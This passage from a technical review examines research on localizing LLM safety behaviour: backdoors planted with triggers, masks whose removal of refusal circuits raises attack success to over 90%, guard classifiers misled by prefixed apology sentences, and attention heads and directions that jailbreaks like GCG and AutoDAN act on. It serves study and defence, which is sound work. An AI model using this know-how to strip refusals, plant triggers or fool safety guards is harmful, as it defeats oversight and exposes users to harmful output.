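| Learned set of weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights, same number | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned set of neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons, same number | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight mask suppresses the chosen facts as intended, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The neuron mask suppresses those facts even more, but it harms other facts more than removing random neurons does. Bayazit and colleagues suspect this is because single neurons serve several purposes. The safety studies below use much larger models and mostly mask neurons.

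The terms that protect other abilities are essential. When the researchers dropped the term for other facts, the mask suppressed facts in general. Perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the chosen facts, as intended, but also by about 1,700 on the other facts.

Masks trained with different seeds shared only 3–4% of their weights. Removing the weights from three masks together suppressed the facts about five times as much as removing those from one, but also somewhat impaired other facts (+44.9). Each mask had therefore left behind weights that the model could still use to produce the same facts.

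### Two masks instead of one

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the fullest use of learned masks on safety behaviour so far. It covers two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The first experiments concern backdoors, which are hidden responses that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger.

For each of three backdoors, they fine-tuned every model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger and the planted response. In the first, a nonsense phrase makes the model refuse. In the second, a two-letter string makes it answer harmful requests. In the third, rewriting a news item as poetry makes the model assign it the wrong category.

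They then trained two masks on 100 examples. One mask selects a small circuit $C$ that should carry the backdoor alone. The other selects a large remainder $K$ that should behave like a clean model. For a prompt $x$, the same prompt with the trigger $x_t$, and the planted response $y$, the two losses are

$$\ell(K(x),G(x))+\ell(K(x_t),G(x))$$

$$-\,\ell(C(x),G(x))+\ell(C(x_t),y)$$

where $G$ is the backdoored model and $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its target. The remainder has to give the normal answer whether or not the trigger is there. The circuit has to give the planted response when it is there, and the minus sign pushes it away from the normal answer when it isn't.

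A third loss controls size and overlap. If $k_u$ and $c_u$ are the two mask values for unit $u$, it adds up

$$k_uc_u+0.5\,(1-k_u)+5\,c_u$$

over all units. These are the weights for the backdoor experiments that masked neurons in both the attention and MLP layers. (A "neuron" here is one output of a weight matrix.) The first term penalizes putting a unit in both sets, the second penalizes leaving it out of the remainder, and the third penalizes putting it in the circuit.

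A unit that belongs only to the circuit adds 5.5 to the loss, and a unit in both sets adds 6. Sharing a circuit unit adds only 0.5 more, so the two sets can overlap a great deal if the circuit's units are at all useful to the remainder.

The straight-through estimator allows the masks to be strictly on or off during training. Training a mask takes about half an hour on a single GPU, far less than Edge Pruning needed for CodeLlama-13B.

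### A planted jailbreak trigger

The two-letter trigger is the nearest thing to a jailbreak with a known answer. The researchers know what causes the harmful responses, and they have the model from before the fine-tuning, which didn't respond to the trigger. Removing 0.13% of the units almost eliminated the effect:

| Measure (%) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
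| ASR, same collection of requests | 90.6 | 5.5 | 85.6 | 6.3 |
| ASR, another collection | 96.1 | 5.5 | 89.5 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.6 | 70.9 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.4 | 67.9 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 55.5 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 |

Only the losses on MMLU clearly exceed the reported margins of error. Llama also didn't start producing nonsense, since its responses to triggered prompts rose from 13.1 to 92.0 on a measure of word overlap with the expected answers. This is much better evidence of selective removal than the Llama-2 study provided, although Yu and colleagues didn't compare the result with removing a random 0.13% or repeat the search with other seeds.

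The poetry trigger was harder to remove from Llama. The rate of wrong labels fell from 100% to 15.2% on the collection used for training, but only to 30.1% on another. In Qwen, it fell to 10.9% and 6.6%, respectively. A style has no fixed wording, so it resembles a role-play jailbreak more than a two-letter string does.

Researchers know what triggers the backdoor but not which units carry it, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model. The experiment therefore tests whether a mask can remove a behaviour, not whether the mask finds the units that fine-tuning altered.

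The other mask, for the small circuit, gives a reason for doubt. With only the 1.7% of units in this circuit left on, Llama answered every harmful request that contained the two-letter trigger. But the clean remainder, which has almost stopped responding to the trigger, lacks only 0.13% of Llama's units, so it still contains at least 92% of the circuit.

For the trigger that causes a refusal, the paper reports that 1.70% of Llama's units are in both the circuit and the clean remainder. The circuit itself contains 1.7% of the units, so practically all of it is in the clean remainder. Yu and colleagues read the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. But an overlap can't be larger than the smaller set, so it would be small even if the model used every unit in the circuit for other things.

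The circuit produces the planted refusal when the other units are off. The clean remainder also includes the circuit's units but doesn't produce the refusal, so its other units must be outweighing them. Such a circuit shows what a selection of Llama's units can be made to do, but it is a poor guide to what causes the behaviour in the full model.

### Refusals

For refusals, Yu and colleagues used the original chat models and masked whole attention heads and MLP neurons. They used one mask for a circuit that refuses harmful requests and another for a remainder that complies with them.

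Removing 3.03% of Llama's attention heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of its neurons raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. In Qwen, the two rates rose from 0.3% to 99.2% and from 6.3% to 94.2%.

This lowered Llama's benchmark scores more than removing the backdoor did. MMLU fell from 69.7% to 64.2% and HellaSwag from 54.7% to 52.9%. GSM8K fell to 67.6%, a loss of 2.9 points according to one of the paper's tables and 4.9 points from the baseline in another. According to the paper's introduction, the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities, but that figure matches the ratio of the MMLU scores alone.

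The circuit that can refuse by itself differs from the set whose removal disables refusal. It has 0.32% of the heads, about three, and 1.38% of the neurons. At least 28 of the 31 removed heads are therefore outside this circuit, and at least two-fifths of the circuit's neurons remain in the model that no longer refuses. Because the paper uses one name for both sets, readers could easily misread the two results as showing that a single circuit is both sufficient and necessary for refusal.

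The heads in the first set may not matter much. When the researchers masked only neurons, including those in the attention layers, removing 0.32% of them raised the ASR to 96.1%, whereas removing 8.89% of the heads alone raised it to only 60.2%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Llama's refusals depend on 31 particular heads.

It is also unclear whether the small circuit responds to harm. Its ASR was 0% on both sets of harmful requests, but a circuit that refuses everything or writes nonsense would score the same. The training goal for this circuit covers only harmful requests, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test on harmless ones. With only about three attention heads on, little information from the request can reach the position where the answer begins, so it seems quite likely that the circuit refuses every request.

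Yu and colleagues gave the backdoor circuits a better test by running them on prompts without the trigger. The circuits almost never produced the planted response, so their output does depend on the prompt, even if they don't explain the full model.

### A model that collapsed

Yu and colleagues also repeated the search for the refusal trigger in Llama without the straight-through estimator. Here the ASR is the share of triggered prompts that get the planted refusal:

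| Measure | With the estimator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units removed | 0.42% | 0.10% |
| ASR, same collection | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, another collection | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 67.2% | 25.9% |
| HellaSwag | 57.0% | 23.0% |

The second model has a slightly better ASR, but it solves none of the mathematics problems and scores about 25% on two tests with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. The failed search disabled the trigger by breaking the model as a whole. It also removed fewer units than the successful search, so removing only a few units doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

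Without the estimator, the mask values were fractions during training, and rounding them at the end produced a different model.

Damage of this kind makes results look better in any experiment that counts a falling ASR as success, including the ablations in Llama-2. It makes them look worse when success means a rising ASR, because a model has to write coherent text to answer a harmful request. In the search for refusals, the run without the estimator reached an ASR of only 21.1%, while GSM8K fell to 41.9%. Incoherent output can't explain the 96.9% ASR, but milder damage could still contribute to it, because a model may lose its refusals before it loses its fluency.

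### Comparing with random removal

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests this possibility. It studies refusals in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B before any safety training, and in an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Models like these already refuse some harmful requests, though far from all.

They used one mask over MLP neurons to divide the model into a circuit and its complement, which is everything outside the circuit. Training rewarded the circuit for refusing harmful requests and the complement for complying. The neurons that can refuse on their own are therefore the same ones whose removal disables refusal, which avoids the mismatch in the earlier study. Each circuit had about 1% of the MLP neurons or fewer. On harmful requests from another collection, the circuits always refused and their complements never did.

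They also removed the same number of random neurons from each weight matrix. These are the ASRs on HarmBench:

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, random removal did not help harmful requests succeed, so the circuit matters. In Qwen, random removal produced more than half of the increase that removing the circuit did. The paper describes the increases under random removal as much smaller, which isn't a fair description of Qwen. Each figure also comes from a single random draw, and random sets can differ widely, as Kwon's random vectors did. *SafeSeek*'s refusal results come from different models with stronger safety training, but they need the same control.

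Independent searches on one version of Llama produced circuits with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.26. Two random sets that each held 1% of the units would have a similarity of about 0.005, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most of each circuit is still interchangeable.

Yu, Huang and colleagues then gave the models safety training that could change only the circuit's neurons, and compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Over four training runs, the average ASR for Llama was 5.5% with the circuit's neurons and 20.3% with random ones. The corresponding figures were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral. The circuit's neurons had no such advantage when Qwen was given preference training, which rewards the better of two answers. Both versions reached an ASR of 0%, and the version with randomly chosen neurons trained wrongly refused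 fewer harmless prompts (8.0% against 17.6%).

They didn't test the isolated circuit on harmless requests either. The circuit refuses 100% of harmful requests, while the model it was taken from refuses about half of them, so the circuit may refuse everything.

### Safety classifiers misled by refusals

A safety guard is a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and judges whether the response is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" can mislead many guards when placed before harmful instructions.

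The mistake probably comes from the training data. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", so a guard trained on it can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety. WildGuard, which was trained on this data, switched from "harmful" to "unharmful" on 37.7% of harmful responses when the researchers tried three refusal sentences. Three neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, caused the same change on 0.7%.

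Feng and colleagues adapted the *SafeSeek* method to remove this weakness from seven guards. They trained one mask that split the heads and neurons into a part to remove and a part to keep. For most guards, they trained the part to remove to reproduce the guard's mistakes in about 300 cases where a refusal sentence had changed the verdict. They trained the part to keep on the guard's own outputs for 150 ordinary examples, half of them refusals. For two guards that write out their reasoning, they needed to compare a refusal sentence that misled the guard with one that didn't.

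Removing 0.7–8.6% of the units cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% on one test set and from 20.4% to 4.1% on another. The training cases all had the refusal sentence at the start of the response, but failures also fell when it came in the middle (from 7.7% to 2.3% on the first test set) or at the end (from 12.2% to 2.8% on the same set). The guards still recognized most genuine refusals, though the share fell from 98.9% to 96.9% on average, and from 98.0% to 93.1% for WildGuard.

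Some of the guards also became more likely to label a response harmful. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 77.3% of harmful responses after the removal, up from 64.2%. Its F1, which combines this share (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision), fell slightly. Together, the recall and F1 scores imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%, and that false alarms on the 1,406 harmless responses rose from about 79 to 168. An apology is less likely to change the label when a guard labels more responses harmful, so part of the improvement may come from this shift. In the larger Qwen3Guard, the failures fell from 6.0% to zero while recall and precision hardly changed, which suggests that the weakness can be removed without this shift.

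When Feng and colleagues masked only WildGuard's neurons, the failure rate fell to zero, but the mask damaged the guard. It then caught only 30.1% of harmful responses, down from 67.4%, and its F1 fell from 75.9 to 41.6. A failure is counted only when the refusal sentence changes a correct verdict, so a guard that gives few correct verdicts has few chances to fail. Masking heads and neurons together avoided this damage. The study didn't test removing random units.

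### From triggers and refusals to jailbreak prompts

A planted trigger has a similar effect to a jailbreak but a different origin. The developer of a backdoor trains the model to connect one fixed trigger with one kind of response, which may well concentrate the behavior in a few units that a mask can find. Attackers search for an adversarial suffix without training the model to obey it, so the suffix exploits whatever the model already contains, and different suffixes may exploit different things. Success with the two-letter trigger therefore shows that the method can remove a jailbreak that acts through a few units, but it doesn't make it likely that ordinary jailbreaks act through so few.

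The guard study is closer to the jailbreak case because nobody planted the weakness. It apparently arose from patterns in the training data, and a learned mask still removed most of it. But a guard model only outputs a verdict, while a jailbroken chat model writes a whole answer.

Refusal circuits show what a jailbreak has to overcome but not how it does so, because a prompt can't delete units and can only change their inputs. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that successful attacks suppress some of the attention heads involved in safety, while safety-related features in the middle layers remain substantially active. So an attack may leave much of a refusal circuit active. Researchers could check this by recording the circuit's activity during a successful jailbreak, then replacing it with activity recorded from a refused request to see whether the refusal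 returns. Neither study of refusal circuits ran this test.

Refusals can also appear after a removal that has nothing to do with jailbreaks. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used attribution scores to choose rows of chat models' weight matrices and set them to zero. The models then refused requests about hate and crime, while still answering most harmless requests and writing fluently. Zeroing random rows from the same layers didn't have this effect, so general damage can't explain the refusals. Two scoring methods chose largely different rows, and both sets caused refusals when zeroed.

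Llama-2 may likewise refuse after an ablation because the remaining units now push it towards refusal, whether or not the removed edges carried the suffix's effect. To check for this, researchers could ablate the same edges and give the model harmful requests that it sometimes answers without a suffix. If refusals rise just as much on these requests, the edges aren't specific to the jailbreak.

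## What other localization methods find in jailbroken models

Other researchers have studied jailbroken models using attribution scores, comparisons of activations and trained classifiers instead of learned masks. Some studies locate attention heads that push the model towards compliance, some locate parts that produce refusals, and others find directions or features spread over many parts. At least two of these studies include Llama-2-7B-chat and GCG suffixes, so their results offer a partial check on the Llama-2 circuits.

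### Heads that push towards compliance

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) studied a simpler attack than an adversarial suffix. Some chat models refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but answer when asked how people made them in the past. Because the rewording changes so little, researchers can compare a successful attack with a nearly identical prompt that the model refuses.

One study reworded 100 harmful requests 20 times each, then separated the requests that the model refused only in the present tense from those it refused in both tenses. For each group, the study built circuits with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of two prompts, and kept the top 5,000 edges. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11 of the 1,024 attention heads appeared only in the circuits for the first group, where the attack succeeded.

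Setting these 11 heads to zero lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama from 42% to 29%. In three other models, the same procedure lowered it by 4 to 10 points. Ablating random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 points, so the choice of heads seems to matter. But the ASR on Llama was still more than two-thirds of its original level. If the test used 100 requests, as the search did, the 95% interval for the 13-point drop is about 0 to 26 points. The search and the test also appear to use the same requests, so the effect on new requests could be smaller.

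The comparison is also confounded because Park and colleagues added the model's harmful answer after the past-tense prompt for successful attacks, but a refusal for failed ones. A head found only in the circuits for successful attacks might therefore be processing harmful answers, whatever the tense of the question. Classifiers trained on the heads' activations offer some evidence that tense matters. The classifier for the best head identified a prompt's tense 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

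Their defence, ASGuard, rescales the heads instead of removing them. It multiplies each of the 128 numbers in a head's output by a learned factor, and training adjusts these factors until the model refuses the jailbreak prompts. The researchers then fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, and remove the scaling afterwards. They also tried both steps on ten random heads that appeared in none of the circuits. OR-Bench-Hard, in the last column, is a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake:

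| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, past tense | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% |
| Set the 11 located heads to zero | 29% | 34.7% |
| Scale the located heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| Scale ten random heads | 25% | 43.3% |
| Scale the located heads, then fine-tune | 8% | 66.8% |
| Scale ten random heads, then fine-tune | 5% | 89.0% |

Scaling random heads reduced the attack success rate (ASR) more than removing the located heads did. Learned scaling factors can apparently make almost any ten heads produce refusals, so the defence's success is weak evidence of where the attack acts. After fine-tuning, the located heads give an ASR similar to that of random heads with far fewer wrong refusals, but the defended model still refuses two-thirds of the harmless prompts, more than twice as many as before the defence.

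Park and colleagues repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B with two other attacks. For GCG suffixes, it found heads L0H3 (head 3 in layer 0), L1H24, L30H1 and L31H5. For LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic, it found L24H27 and L28H13. L0H3 was the only head found for more than one attack, appearing for both GCG and the past-tense attack.

This fits the idea that different jailbreaks act through different parts of a model. However, circuits for a single task can also differ a lot when researchers change the prompts, and Park and colleagues don't report how stable their lists are. GCG succeeded on only 15% of requests, so there were few successful examples to search. Park and colleagues also don't report ablating the four GCG heads alone.

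The defence carried over between attacks. A model defended using the past-tense heads had an ASR of 1% on GCG, the same as a model defended using the GCG heads. On LogiBreak, the ASR was 15% with the past-tense heads and 13% with the LogiBreak heads. The defended models also refused many harmless prompts, so they may refuse most unusual prompts, whichever heads the researchers started from.

### Heads that favour "Sorry" or "Sure"

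In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues looked for the components that push most directly towards refusing or agreeing. The paper extends *JailbreakLens* (2024) and covers seven attacks on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families.

They began with 200 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart to each, such as how to protect personal information instead of how to steal it. Classifiers trained on the model's activations gave them a direction that separates the two groups. In Llama-2-7B, the words closest to the two ends of this direction included "Sure" and "Sorry". They then scored every attention head and MLP layer by its direct effect on the logits of these words:

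$$F(x)\,W_U[\text{Sorry}]-F(x)\,W_U[\text{Sure}]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the component's output on prompt $x$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Head L21H14 pushed towards "Sorry" on harmful requests far more than any other head, and head L26H04 pushed most strongly towards "Sure" on harmless ones.

The next table shows how these heads responded to each attack on Llama-2-7B. A value of 1 is the refusal head's average on ordinary harmful requests, or the affirmation head's average on harmless ones:

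| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (for example, a table to complete) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted request) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN (evolved role-play prompt) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
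| GPTFuzz (evolved role-play prompt) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He et al. conclude that all seven attacks suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation, but their results don't support this. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at almost full strength, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly activate the affirmation head. In the other four models, the refusal head also keeps 73–99% of its strength under GCG. It is unclear whether the averages include failed attacks, which matters because GCG worked on Llama-2-7B only 24% of the time.

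The score also captures only a head's direct effect on the output. In the graph that Mehrbod and colleagues used, that means scoring only 1,056 of the 1,592,881 edges, one from each component to the output. A head that detects the suffix in layer 5 and passes the information to L26H04 would score close to zero, which helps explain why the important components all seemed to lie in the later layers. He et al. didn't ablate either head, so their results don't show that L26H04 is necessary for a jailbreak or L21H14 for a refusal.

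The correlation between how much an attack shifted the two heads and how harmless the classifiers rated its prompts was 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation would be expected even without a causal link, because the heads were chosen using the words "Sorry" and "Sure", which were themselves chosen using the classifiers' direction.

The analysis of longer answers is more useful for subnetwork probing. Some successful attacks, including an AutoDAN example, make the model apologize and then give the harmful answer. The refusal head is strongly active at the start of the answer and less active later. Because such an answer doesn't begin with "Sure", a search for the circuit that produces an initial "Sure" would find nothing in it.

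### Parts whose removal disables refusals

Two other groups tested which parts of a model contribute to its refusals of ordinary harmful requests. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that ablating just one well-chosen head could seriously weaken a model's refusals. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) worked with individual weights and traced safety behaviour to about 3% of them.

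Part of the large apparent difference in scale between these results comes from the units. A head in Llama-2-7B has about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the model, so 3% of the weights is equivalent to about a hundred heads. In *SafeSeek*, the masks trained to remove refusals also varied greatly in size with the choice of unit.

A search based on ordinary refusals finds parts that a model needs in order to refuse, but it can miss the parts that a jailbreak changes. Park and colleagues ran one such search, the method of Zhou and colleagues, on Llama-3.1-8B and compared the results with their own. That method often selected heads that appeared in the circuits for both successful and failed attacks, but seldom selected heads found only in the circuits for successful ones.

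### Refusal signals that survive an attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* compares the same harmful requests with and without an attack. The researchers tried about 10,000 attack prompts, some generated with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and others containing many examples of compliance. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the original request and answered the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This filtering avoids the uncertainty about failed attacks in *JailbreakScope*.

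They then measured how much each head in the early and middle layers contributed to refusal at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, they examined the 480 heads in layers 0 to 14. Successful attacks clearly weakened the contribution of 20 heads, most of them in layers 0 to 3, and strengthened that of another 19, mainly in layers 5 to 12. In Llama-3, attacks weakened the contribution of 21 heads and strengthened that of 17, in similar layers.

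To test whether weakening the first set could cause compliance, the researchers gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal:

$$o\leftarrow o-0.8\,r$$

Here $o$ is a head's output at the end of the prompt, and $r$ is the direction in which that head contributes to refusal. The ASR started near 0% and rose as follows:

| Heads changed | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
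|---|---|---|
| Eight of the weakened heads | 81.6% | 95.0% |
| All of the weakened heads | 83.7% | 99.5% |
| The same number of random heads | 10.2% | 4.0% |

This is the strongest causal result in any of these studies. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times, and the sample answers they examined stayed coherent and on topic. They left a full set of ability tests on the altered models to later work. The chosen heads may also have received stronger pushes than the random ones, because the formula as printed doesn't give $r$ the same length for every head.

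The experiment shows that changing these heads is enough to imitate a jailbreak. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that real attacks need to change them. To test that, one could restore the heads to their normal values during a successful attack and see whether the model refuses. The Llama-2 circuit experiment did intervene during real jailbreaks, but it had no control for general damage to the model.

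The evidence for surviving refusal signals is less direct. Successful attacks reduced the average activity of heads in the middle layers of Llama-2 from 0.397 to 0.222, leaving 56% of it, and left 72% in Llama-3. But this average ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes equally hard for it. Ablating the strengthened heads lowered the remaining activity by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so other components must maintain most of it.

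A detector built from such signals gives better evidence. It uses activations that differ between harmful and harmless prompts and needs no further training. Over ten datasets, half harmful and half harmless, its average F1 score was 0.752 in Llama-2 and 0.888 in Llama-3. Using each model's refusals as the detector gave 0.664 and 0.797. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about harm that its refusals don't reflect. Because the data includes harmless prompts, this also tests detection properly, unlike the Llama-2 circuit experiment.

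### A refusal direction and changes for a single prompt

Refusal may also depend on a pattern that many heads and MLP layers write together. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for such a pattern. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction. Scaled to length 1, this direction $r$ can be removed from an activation $x$ by computing

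$$x'=x-(r^{\top}x)\,r$$

The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, with little loss on standard tests of ability. This operation removes only one of the 4,096 dimensions in each Llama-2-7B activation.

A mask over heads or edges can't subtract only the refusal direction. Switching off a head removes everything it writes, including information unrelated to refusal. If dozens of components each write a little along the refusal direction, a mask may have to remove all of them to achieve what a single subtraction does. A behaviour can therefore depend on one direction and still be spread across many components.

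The refusal direction helps explain how a model refuses, but not how a particular attack avoids refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a separate explanation for each prompt. Its method, LOCA, searches for the fewest changes to a model's intermediate activations that turn a successful jailbreak into a refusal. In a Llama chat model, LOCA needed six changes on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after 20.

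This suggests that the right features may differ from prompt to prompt, which could be another reason why Wagle and colleagues stopped no attacks on Llama-2 by removing three features. It doesn't show that removing six would have worked, because LOCA changes activations to produce a refusal, whereas ablation only removes features.

In the earlier layers, the most effective changes were at the tokens of the user's request. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a successful suffix contributes far more than the request to the final tokens of the prompt. Both findings can be true, because the best place to repair a jailbreak may not be where the attack acts. If a suffix prevents information about the request from reaching the end of the prompt, strengthening that information at the request tokens could overcome the suffix.

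### Whether all attacks share the same features

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested a much wider range of attacks, applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained classifiers to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Some classifiers were linear, so they could use only a single direction, and others were small neural networks. These predicted success with at least 80% accuracy on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two.

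Kirch and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was mostly below 70% and often worse than guessing. They take this as evidence that different attacks exploit different features.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the failure is that success rates varied widely between attacks, with a median of 4% on Llama-3.1-8B and a maximum of 40%. A classifier could therefore do well by identifying the attack and predicting success from how often that attack worked, which wouldn't help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues also note that there may be a shared feature their classifiers can't detect.

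Their interventions show that the classifiers captured something the models use. Changing activations in the middle layer until the classifier predicted a successful jailbreak nearly doubled the attack success rate, and changing them in the opposite direction reduced it. Small neural networks guided these changes better than linear classifiers did, and the researchers chose settings that preserved the models' scores on exam questions. They tested the interventions on 100 plain harmful requests, so the experiment shows that features learned from jailbreaks can affect refusals in general, but it doesn't show that removing those features would stop any of the 35 attacks.

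Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, used sparse autoencoders to search for smaller pieces of the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2B.

In one study, researchers identified words in 265 prompts related to harmful ideas in the answers, and grouped the features that were active on those words. They then amplified the top three features in a group and had another model rate the new answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The rating rose in 17.4% of about 10,300 trials, compared with 6.0% for harmless versions of the prompts. Of the answers first rated 1, 4.8% rose to 4 or 5.

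The comparison with harmless prompts shows that the effect depends on the request, but not that these specific features matter. To show that, Das and colleagues needed to amplify random features on the same harmful prompts. This control seems especially necessary given some of their feature groups, such as one that worked well on a prompt about financial crime but contained features for weather forecasts, graphics code and mathematical symbols.

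The prompts also contained no jailbreak. The main model appears to be the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has no safety training, so a low rating may not have meant that the model refused. The features had little effect on an instruction-tuned model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. The study is therefore better evidence about what can make answers more harmful than about how jailbreaks bypass refusals.

### Agreement and conflict with the Llama-2 circuits

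The findings agree most closely on competition between refusal and compliance. Mehrbod and colleagues suggested that Llama-2 balances its safety constraints against the suffix, but supported this only with labels on a circuit diagram. In the same model, He and colleagues found that the refusal head and the affirmation head were both near full strength on GCG prompts. When they decoded the activations for one such prompt layer by layer, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the leading candidates, and "Sure" ranked clearly above "Sorry" only in the last few layers.

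If the push towards refusal survives the suffix, weakening the push towards "Sure" should bring refusals back. Refusals did return when Mehrbod and colleagues ablated their circuits. But the competition between the two pushes also makes this result less specific, since any damage that weakened the push towards "Sure" more than the push towards refusal would have the same effect.

Checking two edges in the trained masks could connect the two studies. The edge from L26H04 to the output should be on if this head helps to produce "Sure". The edge from L21H14 to the output may well be off, because such masks tend to drop components whose effects are outweighed by others. If it is off, restoring it should make "Sorry" more likely.

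Park and colleagues list four heads for GCG, while Mehrbod and colleagues ablated about 80,000 edges. The results differ in size because the searches made different comparisons. Park and colleagues subtracted everything that successful and failed attacks have in common, which left the four heads. Mehrbod and colleagues had no failed attacks to subtract, so their Llama-2 circuits include whatever the model needs to write "Sure" at all.

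A head in the first four layers of Llama-2 has between 2,700 and 3,000 outgoing edges, so the 20 heads that attacks weaken have about 45,000 to 60,000 in total, the same order of magnitude as the number in the ablated circuits. But one intervention changed the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt, while the other removed edges at every position.

The studies also disagree about location. *JailbreakScope* points to layers 21 and 26 of Llama-2, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* points mostly to layers 0 to 3. The first study used a score that counts little of what early heads contribute, and the second looked for weakened heads only in layers 0 to 14. Both could be describing one process, in which a suffix changes early heads and later heads turn the result into a word. An edge mask would suit tracing such a connection, but none of these studies has checked whether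 the Llama-2 circuits contain it.

The evidence on whether attacks share a mechanism is weak. Park and colleagues' separate head lists and the classifiers' poor transfer both suggest that they don't. If so, any defence based on circuits for suffixes would be limited. *JailbreakScope* can't settle the question because it chose its heads using prompts without attacks, and the study of weakened heads can't because it pooled several attacks before classifying them. Training a separate mask on each of two kinds of attack, then testing each circuit on the other kind, would address the question more directly.

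The studies compare as follows:

| Source | Model and attack | What it located | Causal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrbod and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat; GCG | 5% of edges | Zero the edges for the first token | 36–80% refusals, against 28–30% after a random token |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; past tense | 11 heads | Zero the heads | ASR from 42% to 29%; random heads, 1–2 points |
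| He and colleagues | Five models; seven attacks | One refusal head and one affirmation head in Llama-2-7B | None | GCG leaves the refusal head active |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chat models; plain harmful requests | A few heads | Ablate the heads | Much weaker refusals |
| Boyi Wei and colleagues | Chat models; safety behaviour | About 3% of weights | Remove the weights | Weaker safety |
| *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B; several attacks | 20 and 21 weakened heads | Push the heads away from refusal on plain requests | ASR of 83.7% and 99.5%; random heads, 10.2% and 4.0% |
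| Arditi and colleagues | Chat models; plain harmful requests | One direction | Remove the direction | Refusals largely disappear |
| *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* | A Llama chat model; successful jailbreaks | Six changes per prompt on average | Make the changes | Refusal returns |
| Kirch and colleagues | Five models; 35 attacks | Features read by classifiers | Change middle-layer activations on plain requests | ASR nearly doubles, or falls |
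| Das and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B; harmful prompts without a jailbreak | Groups of features, three amplified at a time | Amplify the features | 17.4% of answers more harmful; 6.0% on harmless versions |
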